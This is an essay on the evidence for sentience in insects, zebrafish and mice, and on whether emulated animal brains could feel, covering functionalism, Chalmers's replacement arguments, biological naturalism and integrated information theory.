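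The best evidence that insects can weigh harm against reward comes from bees. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bumblebees with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, in a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Each bee foraged first with all the feeders at room temperature, then with the always-40% pair heated to 55 °C. When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating that pair cut its share of the bees' meals from 50% to 30%. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more willing bees were to use the hot ones.

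The worm's mechanism would not be enough to produce this behaviour. By the end, the number of times bees landed on a feeder and left without feeding had fallen by more than half, which suggests that they had learned to choose by colour or position. They were acting on memories of heat and sugar before they could feel or taste either. The statistical evidence is not overwhelming, however. If bees did not make the trade-off, a difference at least as large as the one the team found would still turn up about one time in 25.

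Nobody has reported an equally clear result for fruit flies. In Asterisk, the philosopher Bob Fischer describes a Korean experiment on flies that carried the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn. After 18 hours without food, ordinary flies drank a liquid laced with capsaicin. The altered flies took a sip, ran off and rubbed their mouthparts, and eventually starved rather than drink more. This is poor evidence of a trade-off, because we might expect a fly weighing hunger against the burn to drink before it starved.

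Flies do better on learning. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, after a single trial pairing a smell with an electric shock, they avoid the smell and still remember it a day later. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues taught flies a harder task, linking something they saw to a punishment that came after a gap. A distraction during the gap disrupted the learning. People seem to need to be aware of such a link to learn it, so Birch counts the result as evidence of sentience. However, the flies did not have to time their response precisely, which the standard test requires of mammals.

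Researchers test for mood by giving an animal an ambiguous signal. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe bees that had learned to find sugar at a blue target and none at a green one. When the target was turquoise, bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water flew to it sooner than other bees did. Bees that had been through a simulated predator attack were more hesitant. Fruit flies show similar biases, and animal welfare researchers use the same kind of test on captive rats. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests a simpler explanation for the faster bees, which is that the sugar had whetted their appetite. Chittka and colleagues answer that motivation is itself a mental state. That answer seems inadequate, since "motivation" may mean only that some neurons now respond more readily. They also cite newer work that compared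 the two explanations and favoured an emotion-like bias, but even such a bias is a way of processing information, and bees might have it without feeling anything.

Gibbons, Birch, Chittka and others reviewed this kind of evidence in 2022 and judged that adult flies met six of Birch's eight criteria for pain. Most other insects met three or four, often because nobody had done the relevant experiments. Ireland (2025) points out in *Six-legged suffering* that flies met more of the criteria than some animals that British welfare law already protects.

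### Does an insect have a midbrain?

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argue from the brain rather than from behaviour. They build on the work of the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who thinks the basic capacity for experience depends on the midbrain, an old structure deep in the brain, rather than on the surrounding cortex. To decide well where to go next, an animal has to combine what it senses, what its body needs and how it is moving into a single model of itself in its surroundings. Merker holds that this model gives the animal a point of view. He points to children born with very little cortex who still respond to the world around them.

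Barron and Klein add that insects build the same kind of model. Much of this modelling happens in the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain that includes the fly's internal compass. They reason that if such a model is enough for experience in vertebrates, it should be enough in insects. All adult insects have a central complex, though it is not fully developed in larvae. Birch therefore counts all adult insects as candidates for sentience, not only the bees and flies that scientists have tested. He thinks doing otherwise would be a double standard, because people already generalise to all fish from experiments on a few species. He admits that this is a judgement call and that another panel of experts might decide differently.

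The main objection is that Merker is wrong about the midbrain. Key, Zalucki and Brown note in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) that removing the visual part of the midbrain from rodents and primates has only modest effects on conscious vision, whereas damage to the visual cortex makes people blind. The children Merker describes often have some cortex left, and some of their responses may be reflexes. Key and colleagues propose that a brain feels a stimulus only if it also tracks and predicts its own processing of that stimulus. This requires several layers of circuits, and they argue that the fly's brain lacks the necessary connections. They conclude that nobody has given good enough reason to drop the assumption that flies feel nothing, though they do not claim to have proved it.

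Klein and Barron had already answered an earlier version of this objection in *Insect consciousness* (2016). They distinguish the capacity for experience from its contents. Damage to the visual cortex takes away sight, but the person is still conscious. They also suspect that Key's self-monitoring circuits amount to a little observer inside the brain. If Key means only feedback and summaries of sensory data, they say, insects have both.

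The reply deals with blindness, but it doesn't establish that a midbrain is enough for experience, because nobody without a cortex has ever been able to tell anyone what they experienced. Birch points out that the argument also assumes the midbrain produces experience because of the general type of computation it performs, and not because of the exact steps or the cells that carry them out.

### Explaining insects without feeling

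A sceptic can accept all these findings and still think they can be explained without feeling. Bees need a model of their own position to find their way home, but engineers can give a drone one too. Some behaviour that looks emotional does not even need a brain. Many animals that cannot escape repeated shocks eventually stop trying, even when a way out appears, and in a person this would look like despair. But experimenters have produced the same effect in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues, who report this result even though it counts against their own view, doubt that antidepressants would help a headless cockroach, though they help some intact insects.

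A better test would be whether injured animals seek out painkillers, since an animal that goes out of its way to take one is presumably in pain. Ireland reports that no study has convincingly shown injured insects doing this, and that some insects avoid painkillers, perhaps because the drugs taste bitter.

One anatomical argument for scepticism is now weaker. The biologist Shelley Adamo wrote in 2019 that there was little evidence of a network connecting the two main regions that process harmful stimuli in the insect brain. Researchers mapping the fly connectome have since found connections between such regions. Fischer also objects to the sceptics' general approach, arguing that neuroscientists may one day explain human behaviour without mentioning pain, and that this won't show that people never suffer. He is right that a mechanical explanation can't disprove feeling. But people can also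 tell us that they suffer, whereas with flies we have only the behaviour that the sceptic has already explained. "A realistic possibility" seems a fair description of fly sentience.

### Zebrafish and mice

The case for fish is stronger, partly because they have passed the painkiller test that insects have not. The biologist Lynne Sneddon gave zebrafish a choice between a furnished tank and a bare, brightly lit one, and they preferred the furnished tank, even after she injected them with an irritating acid. But when she dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare tank, the injected fish spent much more time there. They were giving up the tank they liked for a drug that would help only if they were hurting. Zebrafish also stay near the bottom of an unfamiliar tank, and anti-anxiety drugs make them explore it sooner.

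Some scientists remain unconvinced that fish feel pain, because fish have no cortex like a mammal's. Brian Key has compared people who believe in fish pain to people who believe in Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary teapot orbiting the sun whose existence nobody could disprove. On Merker's theory, the missing cortex doesn't matter because fish have a midbrain.

Researchers can film almost the entire brain of a larval zebrafish, but Birch's category of sentience candidates covers only adult vertebrates. He says the larval and juvenile stages most need further study. The first vertebrate to be emulated may therefore be a larva, whose sentience is less certain than that of the adult zebrafish Sneddon studied.

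Mice have both a midbrain and a cortex, so the dispute between Merker and Key hardly matters for them. When a rodent has learned that a tone comes before a shock, the tone alone makes it freeze, changes its heart rate and breathing, and alters activity in the amygdala, a region also involved in human fear. Nerve injuries make mice oversensitive, and drug companies test painkillers and anti-anxiety drugs on them. Rats, their close relatives, drink more of a painkiller when they have arthritis. Rats will also leave a warm nest where they have plenty of ordinary food and walk through freezing air to get shortbread.

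None of this is formal proof, and a few theorists still disagree. Edmund Rolls, for example, links consciousness to a part of the frontal cortex found only in primates. But Irwin (2020) writes in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* that the large majority of neuroscientists accept that mammals and birds probably have experiences. Birch writes that he has met very few people who can keep doubting that mammals are sentient.

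### A ceiling for the copy

An emulated animal can't be more likely to feel than the living animal it copies, because doubt about the copying can only lower the chance. Someone who thinks it 5% likely that roundworms feel, 40% likely that flies do and 98% likely that mice do can't give the copies higher probabilities, even if they are certain that a perfect copy feels whatever the original felt. Better microscopes and faster computers won't raise those limits, although new experiments on living animals might.

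Moral concern about an emulated mouse would be harder to dismiss than concern about an emulated fly. Many scientists would say that real flies probably feel nothing, but almost nobody would say the same of mice. Someone who wanted to run a pain experiment on an emulated mouse with a clear conscience would therefore have to explain what the copy lacks that a real mouse has.

The ceiling applies only if the copy has nothing that the animal lacks. Many of the flies that hobbyists built in September had trained programs attached to the connectome. The added program might make such a hybrid feel something even if real flies feel nothing. The ceiling would also not apply if computers had some experience regardless of what they were running, but that experience would have nothing to do with copying an animal.

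People's reasons for thinking that an animal feels also affect how close they should put its copy's chance of feeling to the animal's own. Anyone who accepts Barron and Klein's argument believes that experience comes from a certain kind of processing, which a faithful copy of a fly would also do. They may be unsure whether flies feel and still think a copied fly almost as likely to feel as a real one. Someone who is confident that mice feel because mouse brains are made of the same tissue as human ones gives the original animal a much higher chance, but has no similar reason to think that a program's chance would be close to it. Barron and Klein themselves did not draw this conclusion about copies. In *What is it like to be a bee?* (2018), they looked forward to emulating an insect's nervous system once somebody had mapped it, as a way to test theories of what it computes. Earlier in the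 article, they listed robots, along with rocks and plants, among the things that have no experience.

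## Would a perfect copy of the brain's computations feel what the animal feels?

Suppose somebody builds a perfect version of the insect emulation that Barron and Klein hoped for. Every simulated neuron responds to every input, including slow chemical signals, as the living neuron would, and the virtual fly learns, gets hungry and runs away just as the real one did. With no doubts left about the copy's accuracy, the only question is whether the right computation is enough for feeling.

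Functionalists think it is. Applied to a fly, their argument goes like this:

1. The living fly has experiences.
2. What the fly experiences depends only on the functional organisation of its nervous system: what parts it has, what states they can be in, and how each part's state depends on the other parts and on the senses.
3. A perfect emulation, while it is running, has the same functional organisation.
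4. Therefore a perfect emulation has the same experiences as the fly.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Some people doubt that flies feel anything. Biological naturalists deny that organisation is all that matters. Others doubt that a program really has the fly's organisation, rather than just describing it.

### Replacing a fly's brain one neuron at a time

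The best-known argument that only organisation matters comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a headache. Chalmers claims that two systems with the same organisation, in corresponding states, have exactly the same kind of experience. Their organisation must match in enough detail to determine everything they would do in any situation. He thinks matching a brain neuron by neuron is probably enough, but if other cells turn out to matter, the copy must include them too.

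The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China passing signals to one another as neurons do, and found it bizarre that this could create a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre for a lump of neurons to create a mind, yet it does. Since intuition alone doesn't settle the matter, he assumes that a silicon brain with the right organisation would feel nothing, and argues that this leads to an absurd conclusion.

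His example is a person, but the procedure also works for a fly. The finished FlyWire map has 139,255 neurons. Assume that the living fly feels, and that a fly with an identically organised silicon brain does not. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that detects the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have received, works out the response, and passes the same signals to the same neighbours. The rest of the brain carries on as before. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and joins the two chips with a wire, since they don't need chemicals to communicate. After 139,255 replacements no neurons are left, and the fly has behaved normally throughout.

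By assumption, the fly had experiences at the start and has none at the end. The experiences might have vanished all at once, say at the 81,402nd replacement, even though that step changed less than a thousandth of one percent of the brain. The surgeon could then switch all of the fly's experiences on and off by swapping that one neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because the known laws of nature contain no such jumps, and there is no reason for the jump to come at one neuron rather than another.

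The other possibility is that the experiences faded. After 70,000 replacements, the fly's experience of smelling vinegar might be much fainter, even though the fly heads for the vinegar as readily as before.

Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, who is watching a basketball game with about half his neurons replaced. Joe's brain is organised as it always was, so he says, and believes, that the players' shirts are bright red and that his head is throbbing. If his experience has faded, he sees a pale pink and feels only the mildest twinge. He would then be wrong about nearly everything he experiences, with no way of finding out, even though he is rational and paying attention. Chalmers argues that conscious beings are not like this. Some people with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired, unlike Joe's. If experience neither vanishes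 suddenly nor fades, it must still be there after the last neuron has been replaced.

The philosopher John Searle described the same operation differently. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient could not form this horrified belief without some change in how his brain works, and by assumption there has been none.

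The fading argument shows at most that the silicon brain has experiences. That brain might still see blue where the original saw red. Chalmers's second argument, about "dancing" qualia, is meant to rule this out. If the two brains see different colours, two stages in the series, no more than a tenth of the brain apart, must differ noticeably, because nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps. In a fly, a tenth is about 13,900 neurons. The surgeon builds a silicon duplicate of that tenth, installs it next to the original, and adds a switch that puts one or the other in control. Each flip changes the colour seen, but the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. A person staring at an apple would see it turn from red to blue and back with each flip, without noticing.

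Chalmers adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while the brain keeps working the same way. If the material made a difference to experience, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our noticing. He offers both arguments as reasons to find functionalism plausible, not as proof. They concern what is possible under the actual laws of nature, so he can still accept that a silicon brain without feeling is conceivable.

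### Can Joe be wrong?

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) reports that Chalmers used to think the dancing argument was the stronger of the two but now prefers the fading one. Block replies to the fading argument that Joe is not healthy, because whatever normally lets people know about their own experience is failing in him. If Chalmers insists that Joe's mind is working properly because it is organised as before, he assumes that only organisation matters, which is what he set out to show. Birch similarly argues that anyone who thinks the material matters will expect introspection to become unreliable as the chips go in.

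For the same reason, a real operation might not settle the question. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested asking patients whether their experience changes when an implant takes over part of their brain. Birch says that if they reported a loss, the engineers might have failed to copy some function inside the neurons. If they reported no change, a sceptic could say that the implant had made them misjudge their own experience. Chalmers already expects a patient with a perfect implant to report no change, and thinks this would be hard to dispute.

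Mogensen looks for an alternative to both vanishing and fading. Imagine gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. Halfway through, there is no clear answer to whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it certainly hasn't become a bronze of someone else. Similarly, if a conscious experience is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue, there may be no clear answer to whether Joe still has his original, vivid experience, though he certainly doesn't have a paler one. In that case, he is never both conscious and wrong about what he feels.

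This requires assuming that consciousness allows borderline cases and that each part of an experience is conscious only as part of the whole. Without the second assumption, the surgeon could start by replacing all the visual neurons, and Joe would then be fully conscious but blind without knowing it. Mogensen admits that both assumptions are controversial, although Chalmers accepts the second. The argument shows that someone can believe consciousness requires living tissue without accepting anything absurd about Joe, but it gives no reason to think that the belief is true.

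### Flies have no opinions about their experience

Joe's case seems absurd only because Joe has beliefs about what he feels. Chalmers restricts his claim to rational beings with the "appropriate conceptual sophistication", and a fly almost certainly doesn't qualify, even if it has experiences. If vinegar smells faint to a fly when it used to smell strong, the fly isn't mistaken about anything, because it never had a belief about how strong the experience was. And if a fly never notices its experiences, it isn't strange that it fails to notice them dancing.

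It would still be odd for a fly's experience to vanish when a single neuron is replaced, whatever the fly believes. But a sceptic no longer has to accept such a sudden loss, and can say instead that the experience fades.

A functionalist can reply that this would be unlike any fading we know of. When people fall asleep, their experience fades and so do their reactions. A dog sees fewer colours than a person and is worse at telling them apart. In the half-silicon fly, experience would fade while the fly went on smelling, learning and escaping as well as ever. This reply has some force, but it is weaker than the argument about Joe because it extends a pattern from ordinary brains to a brain full of chips, where the sceptic expects it not to hold.

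Dancing seems stranger when the experience is pleasant or unpleasant. If the surgeon's switch turned a mouse's pain into pleasure without changing how its brain is organised, the mouse would go on licking its injured paw and avoiding the place where it was hurt, but it would feel pleasure as it did so. That is hard to believe even of an animal that has no beliefs about its feelings, because bad feelings go with avoidance too regularly to be a coincidence. So if an emulated mouse feels anything when it is injured, it probably feels something bad. This argument doesn't count against the sceptic's view that the emulated mouse feels nothing.

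The best argument for animals starts with people. Someone convinced by Joe's case that human experience depends on organisation and not on material has nearly as good a reason to believe the same of a mouse. A mouse's neurons are made of the same materials as a person's and use mostly the same chemical signals. It would be strange if the material made no difference to a person's pain but determined whether a mouse felt any.

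The argument is weaker for a fly, whose brain is arranged very differently from a person's. If flies feel, they may do so for reasons that have little to do with why people feel. A sceptic could also say that Joe's case applies only to brains that can judge their own states. But a sceptic who also thinks, as Key and his colleagues do, that feeling requires such self-monitoring would say that living flies feel nothing either, so the copy would have no experience to lose.

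### Does a simulated storm make anything wet?

Chalmers's silicon brain has a separate physical chip for each neuron. An uploaded fly would be a program on an ordinary computer, which stores each neuron's state as numbers and updates them using far fewer processors than there are neurons. Even if organisation is all that matters for consciousness, someone still has to show that the running program has the relevant organisation.

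Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He thought that mental states in people and animals come from the causal powers of their brains, and that a machine would need equal powers to have mental states. Searle wrote that confusing simulation with duplication "is the same mistake, whether it is pain, love, cognition, fires ...". Even a detailed computer simulation of a storm makes nothing wet, so he saw no reason to expect a simulation of pain to hurt.

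One answer to the objection that a simulated storm leaves the computer room dry is that the storm could only wet a simulated town. Similarly, a simulated pain would hurt the emulated fly, if it hurt anyone, rather than the programmer. This explains why the simulation doesn't have these effects outside the computer, but it doesn't show that the emulated fly feels anything.

Some things can be reproduced by simulating them. A simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 does get 42, and a simulated chess player can beat you, because a calculation consists of certain steps, whatever carries them out. Simulating a storm doesn't produce a storm, because that takes wind and water.

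A simulation can reproduce some of an animal's features but not others. A simulated gut wouldn't digest food, but a faithful simulation of a fly's internal compass would keep track of direction as the original does, and could even steer a robot. In 2014 OpenWorm connected an early version of its simulated worm to a Lego robot. Birch describes how a sonar sensor activated the model's touch neurons, while its motor neurons drove the wheels. The robot stopped when something stimulated its nose.

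Functionalists say pain is more like keeping track of a direction than like digestion, because they think pain is whatever registers damage, draws the animal's attention and changes what the animal does next. Searle would say that a program could do all of this and still only simulate pain. The storm example illustrates his view but is not an argument for it, because it persuades only people who already think that pain is like rain. The calculator example is weak as an argument for functionalism for the same reason.

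Functionalism also implies something that many people find impossible to accept. Chalmers imagines replacing the chips with tiny people who pass the signals by hand. They gradually take over one another's jobs, leaving written notes, until one person does everything with a pile of paper. He thinks that as long as the notes preserve the brain's causal organisation, the system would have the original experiences, though the person doing the work would not share them.

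Even with neurons as simple as those in Shiu's model, each governed by two equations, a clerk working without sleep would need nearly 900 years to simulate one second of the fly's life. This assumes ten seconds for each equation and time steps of a tenth of a millisecond. Chalmers thinks our intuitions about whether such slow arithmetic could produce an experience, such as the smell of vinegar, are unreliable. He admits that the dancing argument doesn't quite rule out a change in experience when a system runs at a very different speed, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to matter. Supporters of integrated information theory avoid the problem because they think a brain of separate chips might feel but a program on an ordinary computer would not.

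### Birch's conditional claim

Birch doesn't think we have to settle this argument before deciding how to treat an emulation. He says that if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse shows the same behaviour that made the living animal a sentience candidate, the emulation is a candidate too. He accepts that feeling may depend on very small processes that an emulation could omit without any change in behaviour. But he thinks there is a realistic possibility that it doesn't depend on them, and that "we should not run that risk". An emulated roundworm would not be a candidate, because the living worm isn't one.

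This claim is about precaution, so it requires only that functionalism might be true. Birch said on the 80,000 Hours podcast he still thinks the living animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation.

He treats language models differently, although they are also programs, because the gaming problem makes what they say about feelings almost worthless as evidence. When he was finishing his book in December 2023, he thought no language model was a sentience candidate, mainly because nobody had a sound way to test one. He wanted researchers to look inside the models for the kinds of processing that theories link to consciousness.

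The gaming problem doesn't arise for an emulated fly, so if one nursed an injured leg, Birch would take its behaviour at face value, as he does with a living fly. That makes sense as long as the behaviour comes from the copied brain and not from training added to it. Birch told 80,000 Hours that artificial sentience might be more likely to come from emulating an insect than from building the most intelligent systems.

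### What follows for an imperfect copy

A functionalist who accepts all of this need not think that Eon's fly feels anything, because it lacks most of a living fly's organisation. Matching the animal's behaviour exactly would not be enough either, because a program could do that by looking up every response in an enormous table, without having anything like a fly's organisation.

Functionalists don't have to believe that a perfect silicon copy is possible. Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only living cells can be organised the way a brain is. If chips can't do everything that neurons do, a silicon brain would not have the same organisation as a living one, so the principle would not apply to it.

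Functionalists also disagree about how much detail matters. Some think the general type of processing is enough, even if the steps and the hardware are quite different. Birch calls this large-scale computational functionalism. On this view, a rough copy of a fly could feel as long as it had the right overall design. Others think what happens inside each neuron matters too, and they might doubt that even a copy with every neuron in place could feel. Both groups would say a perfect copy feels what the animal feels.

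An imperfect copy won't necessarily feel less than the original. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that engineers build by averaging the brain scans of thousands of people. At first Emma's processing is so disordered that nobody can tell whether it involves any experience. After a long period of adjustment it resembles dreaming or psychosis, and later it becomes coherent. An unfinished mouse emulation might go through something similar and feel things that no living mouse has felt, some of which could be worse than anything in the original animal's life.

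## Could feeling depend on a living body or a particular kind of hardware?

Biological naturalists, who tie feeling to life, and supporters of integrated information theory both think that even a flawless emulation might feel nothing. Supporters of integrated information theory don't think a system has to be alive to feel, but they think feeling depends on the physical machine rather than the program it runs. They expect an ordinary computer to score close to zero on the theory's measure of consciousness, whatever it simulates. If either group is right, an emulated mouse on today's computers feels nothing, even if it behaves exactly as if it were in pain.

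### A brain with a body to keep alive

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the best-known recent case for biological naturalism in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a prize-winning essay from January 2026. He gives a longer version in an academic paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*.

Seth thinks the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses, and adjusts its predictions when different signals arrive. A person sees the brain's current best prediction rather than the raw signal. These predictions help the person find out what is in the world, such as a coffee cup on a table. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, to help keep them within safe limits. It can do this because a system that can predict a quantity can also control it.

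Seth argues that this difference explains why emotions don't feel like sights. A visual experience has shapes and positions, whereas an emotion is mostly good or bad because it reflects how well the body is being regulated. If he is right, sentience in particular originates in the processes that keep an organism alive.

A program can also predict and regulate, so Seth needs a further step. He points out that the work of staying alive goes on inside every cell. A neuron, for example, continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production, and a computer doesn't do it. Seth connects the cell to the mind through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory in which anything that keeps itself in existence in effect reduces errors in predictions about its own state. On this theory, metabolism and perception are versions of one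 continuous physical process, which an algorithm can only approximate. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the theory's larger claims, including how literally to take the link with metabolism.

He also gives examples of signalling that is hard to separate from the cell's chemistry. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons seem to fire to prevent a build-up of harmful by-products of their own metabolism. The biochemist Nick Lane goes further, proposing that electrical fields from mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, help to generate conscious states, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting these fields.

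Seth claims that life is probably necessary for consciousness, not that everything alive is conscious. He says he has no conclusive argument for this and that most of his colleagues disagree.

### Would virtual needs be enough?

If feelings come from regulating a body, programmers could give the emulated animal a body to regulate. A virtual mouse could have a blood sugar level that falls as it runs, a temperature that drifts, and a rule that it dies if either gets too high or too low. The model could also include the by-products that make neurons fire, as one more number for each cell. Eon's fly has no such body to regulate and is never hungry or full. A faithful emulation would need one anyway, because hunger changes what animals do.

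Like Searle, Seth distinguishes simulating a process from bringing it about. The virtual mouse's blood sugar is a number, and when it reaches zero, nothing in the computer starves. Functionalists might respond that the hunger only has to be real for the mouse. Seth replies that this assumes a simulated mouse can have experiences, which is the question in dispute. He is right, but his distinction doesn't settle that question either.

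A robot that has to find its own charging point is a harder case. Its need is real, because a flat battery will stop it. But it doesn't make or repair its own parts, so it still doesn't meet Seth's standard. He doesn't require carbon, so a machine of any material might count as alive in the sense that matters if it continually rebuilt itself.

Seth also sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to upload themselves. If networks of very simple model neurons capture everything important about a brain, it is natural to think that the mind is a computation. But if an upload needs a very detailed model of the brain's chemistry, that suggests something other than computation matters, and a simulation may not supply it. This isn't quite a contradiction, because an upload might need the chemistry to determine which signals neurons send, and a program can calculate that. The need for detail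 would then show only that the computation is complicated.

### Does life explain consciousness or only accompany it?

One simple reason Seth gives for taking his view seriously is that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive. But those beings are also all made largely of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't think carbon is required. We can't tell which of their shared features matters just by listing conscious beings. The philosopher Tom McClelland (2024) similarly argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that we can't tell from evidence about living organisms whether consciousness needs biology or merely comes with it in the cases we know.

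A biological naturalist therefore has to show that being alive explains something about experience. Seth's account of emotion is a serious attempt, because it gives a reason why some experiences feel good and others bad. But that reason relies on regulation, which a program can also do. Requiring the regulation to extend to the chemistry of each cell does little to explain why hunger is unpleasant. A reader made much the same complaint under a repost of *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026), a summary of Seth's essay. The reader accepted that brains have no clear division between hardware and software, but could not see why consciousness should require the lack of one.

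Bacteria and plants produce themselves too, and few people think they have experiences. Seth leaves open what separates conscious living things from the rest. In animals the difference presumably has something to do with the nervous system, and a functionalist will suspect that this difference is all consciousness needs. Even if Lane turned out to be right about anaesthetics, that wouldn't settle much, because consciousness could depend on a process without being a form of it, just as a computer's arithmetic stops when the power is cut but isn't a form of electricity.

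The philosopher Ned Block suggests, more narrowly, that consciousness may depend on the way nervous systems constantly convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. But this conversion could also accompany consciousness without being necessary for it. A nervous system that used only electrical connections would be fast but hard to rewire through experience, and one that relied on spreading chemicals would be slow. Evolution may have combined the two for practical reasons unrelated to feeling.

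Seth's view could still be right despite these replies, but they weaken the claim that science has already established a link between life and feeling. Such a finding would justify ignoring a faithful emulation.

### Rhythms in a fly's brain

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who writes about animal minds, avoids some of these problems by picking out a feature of nervous systems that changes when consciousness does. He distinguishes two kinds of brain activity in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026). One is the firing of neurons that affect particular other neurons, which models like Shiu's imitate. The other is slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms, produced as charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of huge numbers of cells. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up these rhythms. The rhythms and the firing influence each other, but he argues that neither is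 just a coarser description of the other.

These rhythms differ between sleep and waking, under anaesthesia, and when a person concentrates or relaxes. Flies show similar patterns. *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (Godfrey-Smith, 2023) describes two experiments in the tradition of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies attention in insects. In the first, researchers moved a shape across a fly's field of view and found a response at 20 to 30 cycles a second, known as the beta range. This response changed when they rewarded the fly, and it was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. A slower wave recorded at the same time did not weaken in this way.

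In the second experiment, Martyna Grabowska and her colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Each fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of the object it was attending to, which was normally the large one. The team then used light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain, training the fly to associate the small object with reward. Afterwards the fly was more likely to attend to the small object, and its beta rhythm synchronized with that object's flicker.

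Many neuroscientists regard such rhythms as an unimportant by-product. Pendulum clocks can fall into step with one another, and simple rhythms occur even in jellyfish-like animals, which probably aren't conscious. Godfrey-Smith admits that the fly experiments show only an association. It would be more convincing to change the rhythm directly and see what happened to the fly's attention. Researchers have done something like this in people, using a device on the scalp to make one slow rhythm more synchronised, and the people did better at memory tasks. That suggests the rhythms affect memory, but it doesn't show that they contribute to consciousness.

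He also offers a more speculative reason. At any moment, a person's experience includes what they are attending to, along with their mood, their energy, background noise and the feel of their body. Large-scale rhythms seem to him suited to explaining this because many influences modify them at once.

Shiu's fly model has no spontaneous rhythms, because its neurons stay silent until something excites them. A better model could include rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith says a computer that calculates a rhythm still doesn't have one. He thinks an artificial fly might not have to be alive, but that real electrical activity would have to spread through its hardware, with something like cell membranes at each node. The sizes and shapes of the parts would also have to affect the rhythms.

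Godfrey-Smith argues that a computer never does exactly what a brain does, not that two systems could do exactly the same things inside and differ in consciousness. Some process will take a millisecond longer, or two events will be slightly less synchronised. He uses this against the argument from gradual replacement, since these small differences would accumulate as chips replaced neurons. Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so a duplicate only has to stay within the range of what the original might have done anyway. Godfrey-Smith responds that neurons also change with use, and that these effects compound over time.

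For the treatment of animals, tiny differences in timing seem less important than Godfrey-Smith suggests. Two living flies differ by far more than a few milliseconds, yet if one feels, the other surely does too. The evidence so far does not show whether real rhythms matter in themselves or only through their effects on which neurons fire. If only the effects matter, a program that calculates them correctly leaves nothing out. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have more reason to be careful with living animals, including those very unlike us, than with any program on a present-day computer.

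### Why integrated information theory ignores the program

Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who created integrated information theory, starts with what he takes to be essential features of any experience, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. His answer is that its parts must constrain one another as a whole. The theory measures this with a quantity called phi, written Φ. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

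1. Identify the system's physical units, such as the neurons in a brain or the transistors in a computer, and work out how each one's state depends on the others.
2. Take a group of units and calculate how far its present state narrows down its own past and future states.
3. Divide the group at the point where the division makes least difference, and calculate again. The loss is the group's integrated information. If there is no loss, the group is not really a single thing.
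4. Do the same for every overlapping group, and at every scale of size and time. Only the group and scale with the highest score count as conscious.

Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting the connection in either direction makes one switch's next position a coin toss, so every cut loses information and the pair is integrated. If the second switch copies the first but the first doesn't copy the second, there is no connection from the second to the first. A cut in that direction loses nothing, so the pair scores zero for integration. Any network in which signals run only forwards scores zero for the same reason.

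An emulated fly's program is not part of this calculation. In a living fly, each neuron is a physical object with its own connections. In the computer, the processor fetches the numbers for one neuron, updates them, writes them back and moves on to the next, using the same circuits each time. Each transistor's state depends directly on only a few others. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch therefore expect a digital computer to score very low, even while it runs a perfect simulation of a human brain.

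Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, compare consciousness to mass. A computer simulating a giant star does not bend space and time around itself as a real star would, and they think that simulating a brain likewise does not produce consciousness. In their view, the computer is as real as the brain, but whether it is conscious depends on its own physical parts rather than on what it simulates.

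This conclusion is the same as Seth's, but the reason is different. *Life as Plasmas* (2026), which defends a view closer to Seth's, notes that integrated information theory doesn't require a system to keep itself in existence.

### Four logic gates and their simulator

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked through an example small enough to calculate. They took a network of simple on-off units and a basic computer, built from the same kind of units, that simulated the network perfectly. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022, later revised), the network has four logic gates and the computer has 117.

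The four gates form a single integrated whole. The computer as a whole scores zero and splits into small fragments. The character of those fragments is unrelated to the four gates and would be the same if the computer were simulating something else. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports totals of 391.25 for the gates and less than 6 for the computer, in the theory's units. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experiences.

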